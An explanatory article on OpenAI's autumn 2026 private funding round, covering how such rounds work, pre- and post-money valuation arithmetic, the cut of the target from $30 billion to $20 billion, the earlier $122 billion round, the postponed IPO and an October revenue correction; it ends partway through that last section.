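# OpenAI's cut of its funding target to $20 billion in October 2026

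## How a private funding round works

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, spent the autumn of 2026 raising money from private investors. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its target for the round from $30 billion to about $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an initial $1.4 trillion.

In a private funding round, a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange sells new shares to investors it chooses. The money goes to the company. The valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, so a round values the whole business even when the company sells only a small part of it. Companies seldom publish the terms while a round is open. Almost everything public about OpenAI's round comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, Bloomberg, CNBC, the Wall Street Journal or Reuters, and their accounts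 do not always match.

### What OpenAI sells, and why it needs outside money

OpenAI sells access to its AI models. Individuals pay for ChatGPT subscriptions, while businesses pay for workplace versions, coding tools and connections to their own software. The company took in $13 billion in 2025 and expects more than $280 billion in 2030, about half from consumers and half from businesses, according to National Technology's *OpenAI cuts compute spending target to $600bn by 2030*.

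OpenAI's costs come before its revenue. It has to train a model on many chips before customers pay for it, and every answer the model then gives uses more computing, including answers to people who pay nothing. Data centers take years to build, so the company signs contracts now for the capacity it hopes to need later. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a July report by The Information that put OpenAI's chip and data center commitments above $665 billion. In the first half of 2025, the company lost $13.5 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion, according to *OpenAI seen preparing for 2027 IPO at $1 trln valuation*, an Investing.com report from October 2025. A loss can include accounting charges that use no cash, so it is a poor guide to how fast the money runs out. Still, OpenAI has to find cash from sources other than its customers.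 Unlike a loan, new shares carry no interest or repayment date, but issuing them leaves existing owners with a slightly smaller share of the company.

### The stages of a round

A round begins with a pitch, in which the company tells investors roughly how much it wants to raise (the target) and at what valuation. Both numbers can change during talks. The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* described early talks in September 2026 at $1.2 trillion or more. OpenAI then pitched $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) cites two investors who put the opening valuation at $1.5 trillion. Adding the $30 billion of new money to the $1.4 trillion would explain less than a third of the $100 billion difference, so the accounts seem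 to really disagree about what OpenAI asked for.

One or two large investors, called the leads, usually settle the terms, and the others decide whether to accept them. CNBC named Coatue, a New York investment firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates as the leads in OpenAI's round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026).

Investors then commit to putting in a stated sum, and the part of the round each one ends up with is its allocation. The company rations allocations when a round is popular, while investors ask for less when it is weak. A commitment can also carry conditions that must be met before the company receives all the money. When Amazon promised $50 billion in OpenAI's previous round, which closed in March, it made $35 billion of that depend on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to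 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

The company then sets a deadline, because investors otherwise have good reason to wait and see whether the price drops and whether others sign. On Thursday 22 October, OpenAI told investors that it wanted signatures by the end of the following week, CNBC reported, which made the deadline Friday 30 October. Some investors used the time to reduce their commitments. The company can also extend the deadline. The Financial Times reported on 1 December that OpenAI had given investors longer to commit, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

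At the first close, the investors who have signed agreements pay and receive their shares, while the round stays open to others. OpenAI reached this point on 6 November, when investors wired it $11 billion, according to Bloomberg. A first close gives the company money to spend while slower investors decide, and gives those investors some evidence that others were willing to pay the price.

Later closes add money to a round, normally on the same terms. OpenAI's previous round grew from $110 billion when the company announced it in February to $122 billion when it finished. Deutscher writes that OpenAI could take up to $9 billion more after the first close of this round.

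Wealthy individuals often invest last. They buy much smaller amounts through banks and advisers, and gathering enough of them takes work. US securities rules mostly limit private sales to people who pass a test of wealth, income or financial expertise, so the general public cannot freely take part. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned an offering to wealthy individuals at the same $1.25 trillion valuation. The investment site HedgeCo.Net, in *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), also mentions family offices, which manage the fortunes of single rich families.

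### Why a target is not a sum raised

A funding target is the amount a company hopes to raise. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes the $20 billion as a proposed goal, not money OpenAI had raised. In headlines, "a $20 billion round" can mean a target, signed commitments or money already received.

A company may raise more or less than its target. In January 2026 OpenAI was seeking $50 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026), and the round that followed brought in commitments for more than twice that. In a later round that year, OpenAI had by the end of October raised less than half of the $30 billion it first sought, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal.

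When demand falls short, the company can change the amount, the price or both, because nothing binds either side until they sign. A lower price should increase the total that investors will put in, since those who thought the shares too expensive may come back. A lower target leaves demand unchanged but reduces the amount the company needs to raise. OpenAI cut its valuation by $150 billion, to $1.25 trillion, in the week of 22 October, after some investors had objected to $1.4 trillion. A week later it cut its target by $10 billion, to $20 billion. The order suggests that the lower price did not bring in enough buyers. However, share prices were falling that same week, so demand at $1.25 trillion may have shrunk after OpenAI set the new price.

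### Pre-money and post-money valuation

A company's pre-money valuation is the value put on it before the investment, and its post-money valuation is that value plus the cash raised. If the pre-money valuation is *V* and the company raises *A*, the post-money valuation is *V* + *A*, and the new investors own *A* / (*V* + *A*) of the company.

OpenAI's previous round shows how pre-money and post-money valuations differ. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Funding on Track to Top $100 Billion in Latest Round* (2026) cites one person who put the pre-money valuation at $730 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion, which brought the post-money valuation to the $852 billion reported in headlines.

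For the autumn round the same arithmetic gives the following.

| Terms | Pre-money | New money | Post-money | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pitch | $1.40 trillion | $30 billion | $1.43 trillion | 2.10% |
| After the price cut of 22 October | $1.25 trillion | $30 billion | $1.28 trillion | 2.34% |
| After the target cut of 30 October, if $1.25 trillion is pre-money | $1.25 trillion | $20 billion | $1.27 trillion | 1.57% |
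| The same, if $1.25 trillion is post-money | $1.23 trillion | $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | 1.60% |

The stake sold is small in every row. Selling $30 billion of shares at the lower price would have reduced the existing owners' share of the company by an extra quarter of a percentage point, so dilution can hardly explain why a company would defend a $1.4 trillion valuation. The price matters more because it implies a value for all the shares that investors and employees already hold.

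The last two rows are there because the reports conflict on whether $1.25 trillion includes the new money. According to Dina, the figure CNBC reported on 22 October excluded it, which makes $1.25 trillion the pre-money valuation. HedgeCo.Net says the Financial Times reported the same number on 30 October as the post-money valuation. Reuters wrote only that the round "values the company at $1.25 trillion", which could mean either.

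The $1.25 trillion valuation is more likely pre-money than post-money. Bloomberg had described the original $1.4 trillion as a value before new funding, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Bloomberg later put the reduction at $150 billion, and the two valuations are comparable only if $1.25 trillion also excludes the new money. OpenAI also did not know how much it would raise, and it meant to sell to later buyers at the same valuation. A pre-money figure can stay fixed while the total raised changes, as it did in the previous round. With a fixed post-money figure, cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion would have raised the pre-money value from $1.22 trillion to $1.23 trillion, and the share price with it, which would be an odd offer to reluctant investors. The case for post-money rests on one secondhand account.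 If that account is right, the shares are about 1.6% cheaper than the pre-money reading implies, too little to affect any argument about why the target fell.

### Down rounds

In a down round, a company sells shares at a lower price than in its previous round. OpenAI's autumn round was not a down round, even after the cut. The company lowered its asking price, but the new price was still well above what investors had paid in March. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in November that the valuation was almost one and a half times the March valuation.

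To see how the share price changed between two rounds, investors compare the new pre-money valuation with the old post-money one, which already includes the shares sold last time. If OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money, the rise from $852 billion is about 47%. If it is post-money, the rise is about 44%, so Friar's remark does not settle which it is. Both percentages assume that OpenAI issued few other shares in between. Stock grants to employees would make the rise per share somewhat smaller. The valuation would have had to fall by roughly another third, to below $852 billion, for this to be a down round.

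Companies try hard to avoid a down round, partly because of their contracts with investors. Venture investors often hold shares with anti-dilution rights, which compensate them if the company later sells shares for less. Under the harshest version, a "full ratchet", an investor who paid $10 a share before a round at $8 is treated as having paid $8, and so ends up with a quarter more shares. Milder and more common versions take into account how many shares the company sells at the lower price. All versions leave founders and employees with a smaller percentage of the company, because their shares don't have this protection.

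A lower share price also hurts staff. AI companies pay their people partly in stock, and an option to buy shares at last year's price is worth little once new investors can buy them for less. Funds that own the shares have to report a lower value for their holdings and explain this to their own backers. A company that soon plans to hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, has another reason to be careful about the price, because stock market buyers will see the last private price and bargain from it. CNBC reported that OpenAI was pitching the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO.

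Cutting the amount causes fewer of these problems. It doesn't trigger anti-dilution clauses or change the value of anyone's shares, but it leaves the company with less cash.

### What an S-1 contains

An S-1 is the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, before an IPO. It normally includes three years of audited income statements and results for more recent quarters that auditors have not fully checked. It shows how much the company earns and loses, how much cash it uses, what it owes, and what it has promised to buy in future years. The company must also describe the risks to its business, its dealings with insiders, any heavy dependence on particular customers, and who controls the votes. The figures are more credible than leaked ones because buyers can sue over material errors.

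A private company can keep nearly all of this from the public. It shows prospective investors what it chooses and what they insist on seeing, generally under a promise of confidentiality. Fraud law still applies to what it tells them. Outsiders rely on leaks and whatever executives decide to mention. For example, Friar told CNBC on 6 November that OpenAI's business had grown 70% from one quarter to the next, but OpenAI did not publish the accounts behind the number.

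A company may first submit a draft S-1 confidentially for the regulator's staff to review, and need not publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. OpenAI did this in June 2026. It said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026) that it had "not decided on timing yet", and its accounts were still private in the autumn. Its rival Anthropic made its own filing public on 26 October, four days before OpenAI's deadline. The filing showed that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% on the year before, while OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter had become public through a newspaper report.

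## The cut of 30 October 2026

The Financial Times reported the smaller target on Friday 30 October, the day of OpenAI's deadline for signatures. Citing people with knowledge of the matter, it said that OpenAI now wanted about $20 billion, that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares sold off, and that the first close would probably bring in less than $20 billion. Dina summarized the report the next morning for the technology site The Next Web and added that the site had not verified it.

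Within hours, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had so far been promised about $11 billion, 37% of the $30 billion it had first sought. The Russian business daily Kommersant summarized the Journal's report in *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026), published a few minutes before midnight on Friday, New York time, so the date of Monday 2 November given for the report in Tangermann's *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (2026) must be wrong. The $11 billion was therefore counted on the day of the deadline, before anyone could sign late over the weekend.

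On Saturday CNBC confirmed the lower target, according to HedgeCo.Net. A person familiar with the deal also said that the round remained open and that its terms could still change.

Reuters relayed the Financial Times report and asked the parties for comment. OpenAI did not immediately respond, and neither did four of the investors the Financial Times had listed as planning to take part: MGX, a state-backed fund in the United Arab Emirates, and the US firms Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Reuters could not reach a fifth, Founders Fund. The lack of replies on a Friday night is weak evidence either way. EconoTimes noted that evening that OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the round existed.

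### How firm the reports are

Three news organizations with their own unnamed sources agreed on the basic facts, but some of those sources may have spoken to more than one reporter. The agreement is still some evidence, because OpenAI had to give the target, the price and the deadline to every investor it approached, so a reporter could check them with several firms.

Only OpenAI, its advisers and perhaps the lead investors could add up the $11 billion total, since other investors would know only what they themselves had promised. According to Kommersant, the Journal's sources also said that OpenAI had told its shareholders it would collect the rest in the coming weeks, so the total may have leaked from that message. Investors wired the same sum at the first close a week later, which suggests that the Journal had counted firm promises and that the extra week brought in little or no new money.

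People close to OpenAI had a motive to leak the lower target before the first close, because $11 billion is 55% of $20 billion but only about 37% of $30 billion, so the lower target made the round look further along. None of the reports describe such a motive, and the sources may just as well have been investors. Still, the $11 billion is a better measure of investor demand than the target, because a company sets its target partly to persuade investors.

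The cut may not have been exactly $10 billion, because sources describe both targets differently. On 22 October CNBC had described a round of up to $30 billion whose final size was still undecided, according to Ifeng Technology's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report. EconoTimes gave the earlier goal as $30 billion or more. For the new target, Dina gives "about" $20 billion and HedgeCo.Net "up to" $20 billion. If both figures were ceilings, OpenAI lowered the most it would accept and had never promised to raise either amount. Deutscher's later figure of up to $9 billion still to come is consistent with a ceiling, since adding it to the first close gives exactly $20 billion.

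Accounts of that weekend also use "raised" loosely. Tangermann wrote that OpenAI had "only managed to raise" less than half its goal and described the round as if it were over. On 30 October investors had promised money but not yet paid it, and OpenAI was still selling. OpenAI (2026) used similar language on 31 March, when it announced that it had closed its previous round with $122 billion in "committed capital", part of which depended on later conditions. The comparable figure for the new round is therefore the $11 billion committed by the end of October, which was not a final total.

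### The investors who cut back

The accounts of 30 and 31 October do not name the investors who reduced their commitments or give the size of any reduction. It is also unclear how binding those commitments were. OpenAI was still collecting signatures, so an investor who had mentioned $1 billion in mid-October and signed for $500 million on the 30th, for example, would have broken no contract. HedgeCo.Net writes that some investors "opted to reduce their allocations", meaning that they took a smaller part of the round than they could have had.

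By the deadline OpenAI was $19 billion short of $30 billion, and three things could have produced the gap. Some investors may have lowered the sums they had named, as the Financial Times reported. Others may have considered the offer without ever naming a sum, and some may have put off the decision because they knew the round would stay open. The public figures do not separate the three, so the $10 billion cut in the target should not be read as the total of investors' reductions. According to Ifeng Technology, CNBC had described the round on 22 October as close to completion, which suggests that OpenAI or its lead investors then expected far more than $11 billion. However, that expectation may have rested on conversations rather than written figures.

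Whether investors reduced their commitments or declined from the start affects what can be inferred about demand. An investor who lowers a commitment after eight days of falling share prices may be short of money or nervous about the market, and could come back when prices recover. One who declined from the start probably objected to the company or its price. The October reports lean towards the first explanation. The Financial Times linked the reductions to the sell-off in AI shares, and the Journal, in Kommersant's summary, described investors as more cautious and less interested in AI generally. By December, Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, had drawn on newer Financial Times reporting and attributed the lower amount and price to limited investor interest, with backers worried about the valuation. Both accounts could be right, because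 an investor can find a price acceptable in early October and too high at the end of the month without learning anything new about OpenAI.

### A deadline that did not end the round

The deadline gave investors eight days to commit, which turned out to be a bad time to raise money. Anthropic published its stock market filing on the Monday, and the Nasdaq, a US share index heavy with technology companies, fell 2.9% on the Friday. A longer deadline would have let investors wait for calmer markets, but also given them time to study Anthropic's accounts before committing to OpenAI.

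The $20 billion target covered the whole round, including the later offering to wealthy individuals at the same price. The deadline applied only to the first close, which the Financial Times expected to bring in less than $20 billion. The Journal reported that OpenAI would also approach family offices.

With $11 billion secured, the round needed another $9 billion. Raising all of it from wealthy individuals would take 9,000 buyers at $1 million each, or 90,000 at $100,000 each. Family offices can write much larger checks, and institutions that missed the first deadline could still join. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) said only that the offer to individuals might bring the total closer to $20 billion.

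Keeping the price fixed also made it harder to get investors to sign early. An investor willing to buy at a $1.25 trillion valuation but unsure about the market could wait. If technology shares rose, it could still buy at the old price, and if they fell, it could walk away or ask for a discount. Waiting would hurt it only if the round might fill up without it or if OpenAI favored early buyers in some other way. In a popular round, the fear of being left out is enough to make investors sign early, but that fear must have been weak once newspapers had reported that OpenAI was $9 billion short even of its reduced target. The same reports gave holdouts a reason to expect better terms, particularly since OpenAI had already lowered its price once and CNBC's report left open that the terms might change again.

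OpenAI did not lower the price again before the first close, and doing so may have been difficult. The investors who signed by 30 October had agreed to a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Selling the same shares for less a few weeks later would have annoyed these investors, on whom OpenAI most depended, and they might have asked for the lower price too.

### Was it "almost a down round"?

ZeroHedge, a financial blog, called the deal "almost a down round", which implies that OpenAI narrowly avoided selling shares below the March price. The valuations reported during the year do not support this.

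| Valuation | When | Compared with March |
|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | Previous round, closed 31 March | – |
| $1.2 trillion | Talks reported in mid-September | 41% higher |
| $1.4 trillion | First pitch, in most accounts | 64% higher |
| $1.5 trillion | First pitch, according to two investors who spoke to Reuters | 76% higher |
| $1.25 trillion | Price from 22 October | 44% to 47% higher |

The last row gives a range because it is unclear whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money. Either way, the March level was about a third lower, whereas the Nasdaq closed on 30 October 7.8% below its record of 6 October.

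Issuing new shares does not make the phrase accurate either. A company's share price can fall while its valuation rises if it issues enough new shares in between. But to cancel out a 47% rise in valuation, OpenAI would have had to increase its share count by 47% in seven months, on top of the shares it sold in March. Ordinary stock grants to employees add far fewer shares than that.

OpenAI cut its asking price by 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, giving up a little over a quarter of the increase it had wanted since March. If the first pitch was $1.5 trillion, a figure also given in the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI secures $11 billion as valuation falls below target*, the reduction was 17%. The final price was still slightly above the $1.2 trillion given in Hilotin's *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks*, published in mid-September. OpenAI seems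 to have raised its price by about $200 billion after talks began and then dropped most of the increase.

A better argument for ZeroHedge's view concerns the full $30 billion round, which never took place. The investors in the first close bought less than 1% of OpenAI. Their price shows what the most willing buyers would pay for $11 billion of shares, and on 30 October there were evidently too few such buyers to take $30 billion. To sell the full amount that week, OpenAI would probably have had to accept a lower valuation, but it cut the target instead, so how much lower is unknown.

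Nobody outside the talks knows what valuation a $30 billion sale would have required. It could have been below the March price of $852 billion, but that seems unlikely. CNBC reported that investors had approached OpenAI in September about investing, and the talks were then at around $1.2 trillion. For a $30 billion sale to require less than the March price, the investors needed to complete it would have had to value OpenAI at least 29% lower about six weeks later. Some may have done so, but other investors had just promised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, and a missed target alone is not enough evidence of so steep a fall among the remaining buyers.

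## From $122 billion in March to a $30 billion pitch in September

Seven months before the cut, OpenAI finished a round that brought in more than it had first sought. In December 2025, The Information reported early talks at a valuation of about $750 billion. That month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Mulls Funding at $750 Billion Value, Information Says* (2025) gave the amount sought as tens of billions of dollars, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Holds Early Talks to Raise Up to $100Bn* gave a ceiling of $100 billion. Even a $750 billion valuation was a steep increase from October 2025, when a sale of shares by OpenAI's staff valued the company at $500 billion, as Young noted in *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (2026).

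### Who paid for the March round

On 27 February OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. Amazon accounted for much of the growth in the round since December, when Bloomberg reported that the two companies were in initial talks about a $10 billion investment.

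The remaining $12 billion came in March. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) attributed most of it to venture investors. When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI named more than two dozen participants, including Microsoft, and said individuals had invested over $3 billion through banks, a channel it had not used before.

OpenAI ultimately raised $122 billion, 22% more than the highest amount in the December reports. The valuation was $730 billion, slightly below the roughly $750 billion first reported.

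Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90% of the March total, and all three also did business with OpenAI. Nvidia sells it chips, and SoftBank is a partner in its data centers. As part of the Amazon deal, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's Trainium AI chips. An investor that expects to sell OpenAI chips or cloud services can accept a higher share price than a fund that earns money only if the shares rise. All other investors, including Microsoft, put in $12 billion. In the autumn OpenAI asked for $30 billion, and the investors named in the reports were mostly funds. It was therefore asking such investors for about two and a half times what they had paid in March, at a much higher valuation.

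### How much of the $122 billion was cash

OpenAI did not break the $122 billion down by payment date, but the investors' own disclosures show most of the schedule.

Amazon paid $15 billion at the start, and the remaining $35 billion depended on an IPO or a milestone. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, Amazon blacked out the milestone in its securities filing, along with the events that could end its obligation. Once OpenAI reached that milestone, it could require Amazon to pay on five business days' notice.

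SoftBank agreed to pay $30 billion in three equal instalments on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* sets the same $730 billion pre-money valuation for all three payments, so a rise in OpenAI's value during the year would not make the later shares more expensive. Nvidia also planned to pay in three instalments, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

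| Investor | Promised | Paid by about 1 April | Later instalments | Subject to conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion | – | $35 billion |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | – |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | – |
| All others | $12 billion | $12 billion | – | – |
| Total | $122 billion | $47 billion | $40 billion | $35 billion |

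The table is based on the assumptions that Nvidia paid in equal instalments starting in the spring and that the smaller investors paid in full at the close. If so, OpenAI received a little under two fifths of the headline sum immediately.

Amazon paid the conditional $35 billion sooner than the terms suggested. It disclosed in a 31 July filing that it had completed the investment, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, as Drecksler reported in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not disclose which milestones had triggered the payments. OpenAI's confidential IPO filing in June may have counted. While the terms were still under negotiation, Reuters had described one of the conditions as "pursuing an IPO",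 which is less demanding than completing one. A technical milestone would explain the payments equally well. In either case, OpenAI could postpone its listing without losing the money.

SoftBank, meanwhile, was investing borrowed money. It drew $10 billion from a bridge loan for the April payment (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and did the same in July (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). It had put $34.6 billion into OpenAI before the March round. SoftBank may therefore have had little capacity to rescue a weak round in the autumn, though none of the reports says that OpenAI asked it to.

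### The listing moves to 2027

OpenAI's plans for an IPO went back at least a year. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company might file for one as early as the second half of 2026 and could be valued at $1 trillion. A spokesperson said that an IPO was "not our focus" and that OpenAI had set no date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI May Target $1 Trillion Valuation in IPO, Reuters Says* (2025).

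By the spring of 2026, the reported plan had become more specific. Condia's *OpenAi prepares for a $1 trillion IPO by September* reported that OpenAI was preparing an S-1 with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, for a listing by September at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Condia is a small technology site passing on other reports, but the confidential filing in June fits that timetable.

The expected date had moved by August, two months after that filing, when Friar assured employees that OpenAI would go public in 2027, according to CNBC. On 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Fortune that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and ruled out a listing in 2026. Neither gave a date within 2027, and in late October Dina wrote that OpenAI had still not said when it would list.

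Altman gave his reasons to Bloomberg TV on 29 September. He said OpenAI was adjusting to a new level of AI capability and the safety requirements that came with it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, quotes him as wanting to "get our feet under us" without "the pressure of being a newly public company". He also expected investors to be patient.

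Some evidence supports this explanation. In the week of the interview, OpenAI said it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed the company's internal safety standards. OpenAI's technology had also been involved in several security incidents, including one that targeted Australian government websites. A company that holds back a product loses sales, and a newly listed one would have to explain that decision to shareholders who had just bought in.

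However, safety may not have been the only reason. Friar gave staff the 2027 date weeks before Altman publicly cited safety, so the decision probably came before the GPT-6.1 Astra episode. Anthropic had similar safety concerns but kept its plan to list in autumn. Waiting also let OpenAI keep its accounts private and avoid selling shares to the public in the same season as its closest rival, though it has cited neither as a reason.

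### The gap in OpenAI's funding

An IPO normally raises new cash for a company. Under the spring plan, OpenAI would have sold shares to the public by September, just as the payments from its March round were ending. Amazon had finished paying in July, and SoftBank's last instalment was due on 1 October. With the IPO postponed to sometime in 2027, OpenAI faced between three and fifteen months without a scheduled payment from new shareholders.

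OpenAI was still using up cash. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026) compared the announced investment with the $111 billion that OpenAI had just added to its forecast cash burn, the cash it uses up on operations and investments. By this comparison, the February money covered only the increase in the forecast, and OpenAI had to find the rest elsewhere. Its credit line, still unused when the March round closed, was only about $4.7 billion.

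OpenAI had received most of the $122 billion within the previous six months, so it was not necessarily about to run out of money. How much was left in September is not public. The new round would keep OpenAI's reserves up while it waited. Bloomberg's sources called it a bridge round, meaning one that carries a company from one large financing to the next, and said it would provide capital in place of an IPO.

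In mid-September a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the extra funds might let OpenAI push its listing back by one or two quarters, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). The article also mentions acquisitions as a use for the money. The postponement gave OpenAI a reason to raise money, and the new funds would have made a longer delay possible, leaving the company less dependent on stock market conditions in early 2027.

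### An offer at $1.2 trillion and a pitch at $1.4 trillion

The Financial Times reported on 15 September that large investors had started early conversations with OpenAI about a funding round that would value it at about $1.2 trillion. The New York Times reported the next day that OpenAI believed it should be valued at $1.5 trillion or more. The company pointed to demand for Codex, its coding tool, and to its latest models.

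This helps explain why later reports disagree about the opening price. The two investors in Reuters' report may have heard the $1.5 trillion that OpenAI wanted in mid-September, while others first received an offer at the end of the month, when the price was $1.4 trillion. Investors had proposed the $1.2 trillion figure, and there is no sign that OpenAI ever asked for so little.

On 29 September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of around $1.4 trillion. The talks were early and the terms could change. One person told Bloomberg that the demand was coming from investors because revenue was growing strongly. That person may have had an interest in making the round sound popular, but the Financial Times had already reported that investors made the first approach.

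The price would have valued OpenAI above Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in the spring. OpenAI could also use its sales to justify the price. In March the company was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion in annualized revenue (one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve). By late September that figure was close to $70 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026). The pre-money valuation had been about 30 times annualized revenue in March and would be about 20 times at $1.4 trillion, so investors would pay much more for the company but less for each dollar of sales. This argument depended on the revenue figure, and a revised figure became public on 8 October.

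### The push to sign investors before Anthropic listed

Three weeks after the pitch, OpenAI was trying to speed up its fundraising. Reuters reported on 19 October that the company wanted to secure about $30 billion before Anthropic's IPO, then expected in mid-November (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI wants to push its valuation above 1.4 trillion dollars*). After that IPO, investors who wanted to own part of a leading AI company could buy and sell Anthropic's shares on any business day, while OpenAI's would stay locked up until its own IPO.

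OpenAI could present the round as a last chance. The New York Times had described it as one more private round before the IPO, so an investor who declined might have to buy later at the stock market price. That was a reason to invest only if the later price would be higher. Suppose OpenAI raised the full $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, making it worth $1.43 trillion with the cash, and then went public at $1.5 trillion before any new IPO money. The private investors would gain about 5% after months of holding shares they could not easily sell. If they had bought at $1.25 trillion, they would gain about 17%. Investors who waited would also see audited accounts before buying. At $1.4 trillion, the last-chance argument therefore depended on a very high IPO valuation, and it became more persuasive when OpenAI lowered its price.

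### The lower price of 22 October

The proposed valuation fell on Thursday 22 October, three days after the Reuters report. CNBC was the first to report that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Financial Times, citing documents it had seen, wrote that some investors had objected to $1.4 trillion. The cut in valuation is therefore better supported than most facts about the round, which come only from unnamed people. OpenAI declined to comment.

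The new price was only $50 billion above what investors had proposed in September and $250 billion below what OpenAI had then thought it should get, so the investors had largely got the price they wanted. But the September offer came from a limited group, and their willingness to invest at $1.2 trillion did not guarantee that the wider market would supply $30 billion at a similar price.

Some buyers may also have had reasons other investors lacked to accept a $1.25 trillion valuation. One person told CNBC that OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the United Arab Emirates alongside the investment. If the two deals were linked, the Emirati investors could consider benefits besides the return on their shares, as Amazon and Nvidia could in March. CNBC's source did not say whether one deal depended on the other.

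The table sets out the steps from the first reports of the March round to the cut.

| Date | Amount sought | Amount committed | Valuation | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Tens of billions, or up to $100 billion | – | About $750 billion | The Information |
| January 2026 | $50 billion or more | – | – | Bloomberg |
| 27 February | More to come from financial investors | $110 billion | $730 billion pre-money | OpenAI |
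| 31 March | Round closed | $122 billion | $852 billion post-money | OpenAI |
| 15–16 September | – | – | $1.2 trillion offered, at least $1.5 trillion wanted | Financial Times, New York Times |
| 29 September | $30 billion or more | – | About $1.4 trillion pre-money | Bloomberg |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion | – | $1.25 trillion pre-money | CNBC |
| 30 October | About $20 billion | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times, Wall Street Journal |

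If the reports of 29 September and 22 October were both exact, OpenAI had turned its minimum of $30 billion into a maximum, and the amount it sought had begun to fall along with the price. But most accounts treat the amount as unchanged on 22 October.

OpenAI's priorities seem to have changed in the eight days between the cut to its valuation and the cut to its funding target. It first accepted a lower valuation to keep seeking $30 billion, then held that valuation and settled for less money.

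Anthropic's public filing cannot have caused OpenAI's price cut, because it was not published until 26 October, four days after the cut. News about Anthropic could still have played a part, because the company was already meeting prospective investors. According to Young, they had discussed valuing it at about $1.5 trillion, down from an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. Funds in both sets of talks would have had a reason to question OpenAI's price as well.

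The stock market is a less likely cause. US technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value on 22 October, but OpenAI must have set the new price before presenting it to investors that day, and the objections to $1.4 trillion came even earlier. Share prices had been slipping since early October, though, which may have made investors bolder in asking for a discount.

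## The October correction to OpenAI's revenue figure

On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of September, citing documents the company had shared with its backers. Nine days earlier, several news organizations had put the figure at almost $70 billion. OpenAI was then seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and the higher figure had made that price look cheaper relative to revenue than its March valuation.

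### Where the $70 billion came from

Mills (2026) reported the higher figure in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 29 September, the same day Bloomberg reported OpenAI's pitch to investors. People familiar with OpenAI's finances told Mills that annualized revenue had risen more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and that sales to businesses had more than doubled. CNBC put total annualized revenue at $68 billion. The Axios report did not suggest that the revenue had been counted in an unusual way.

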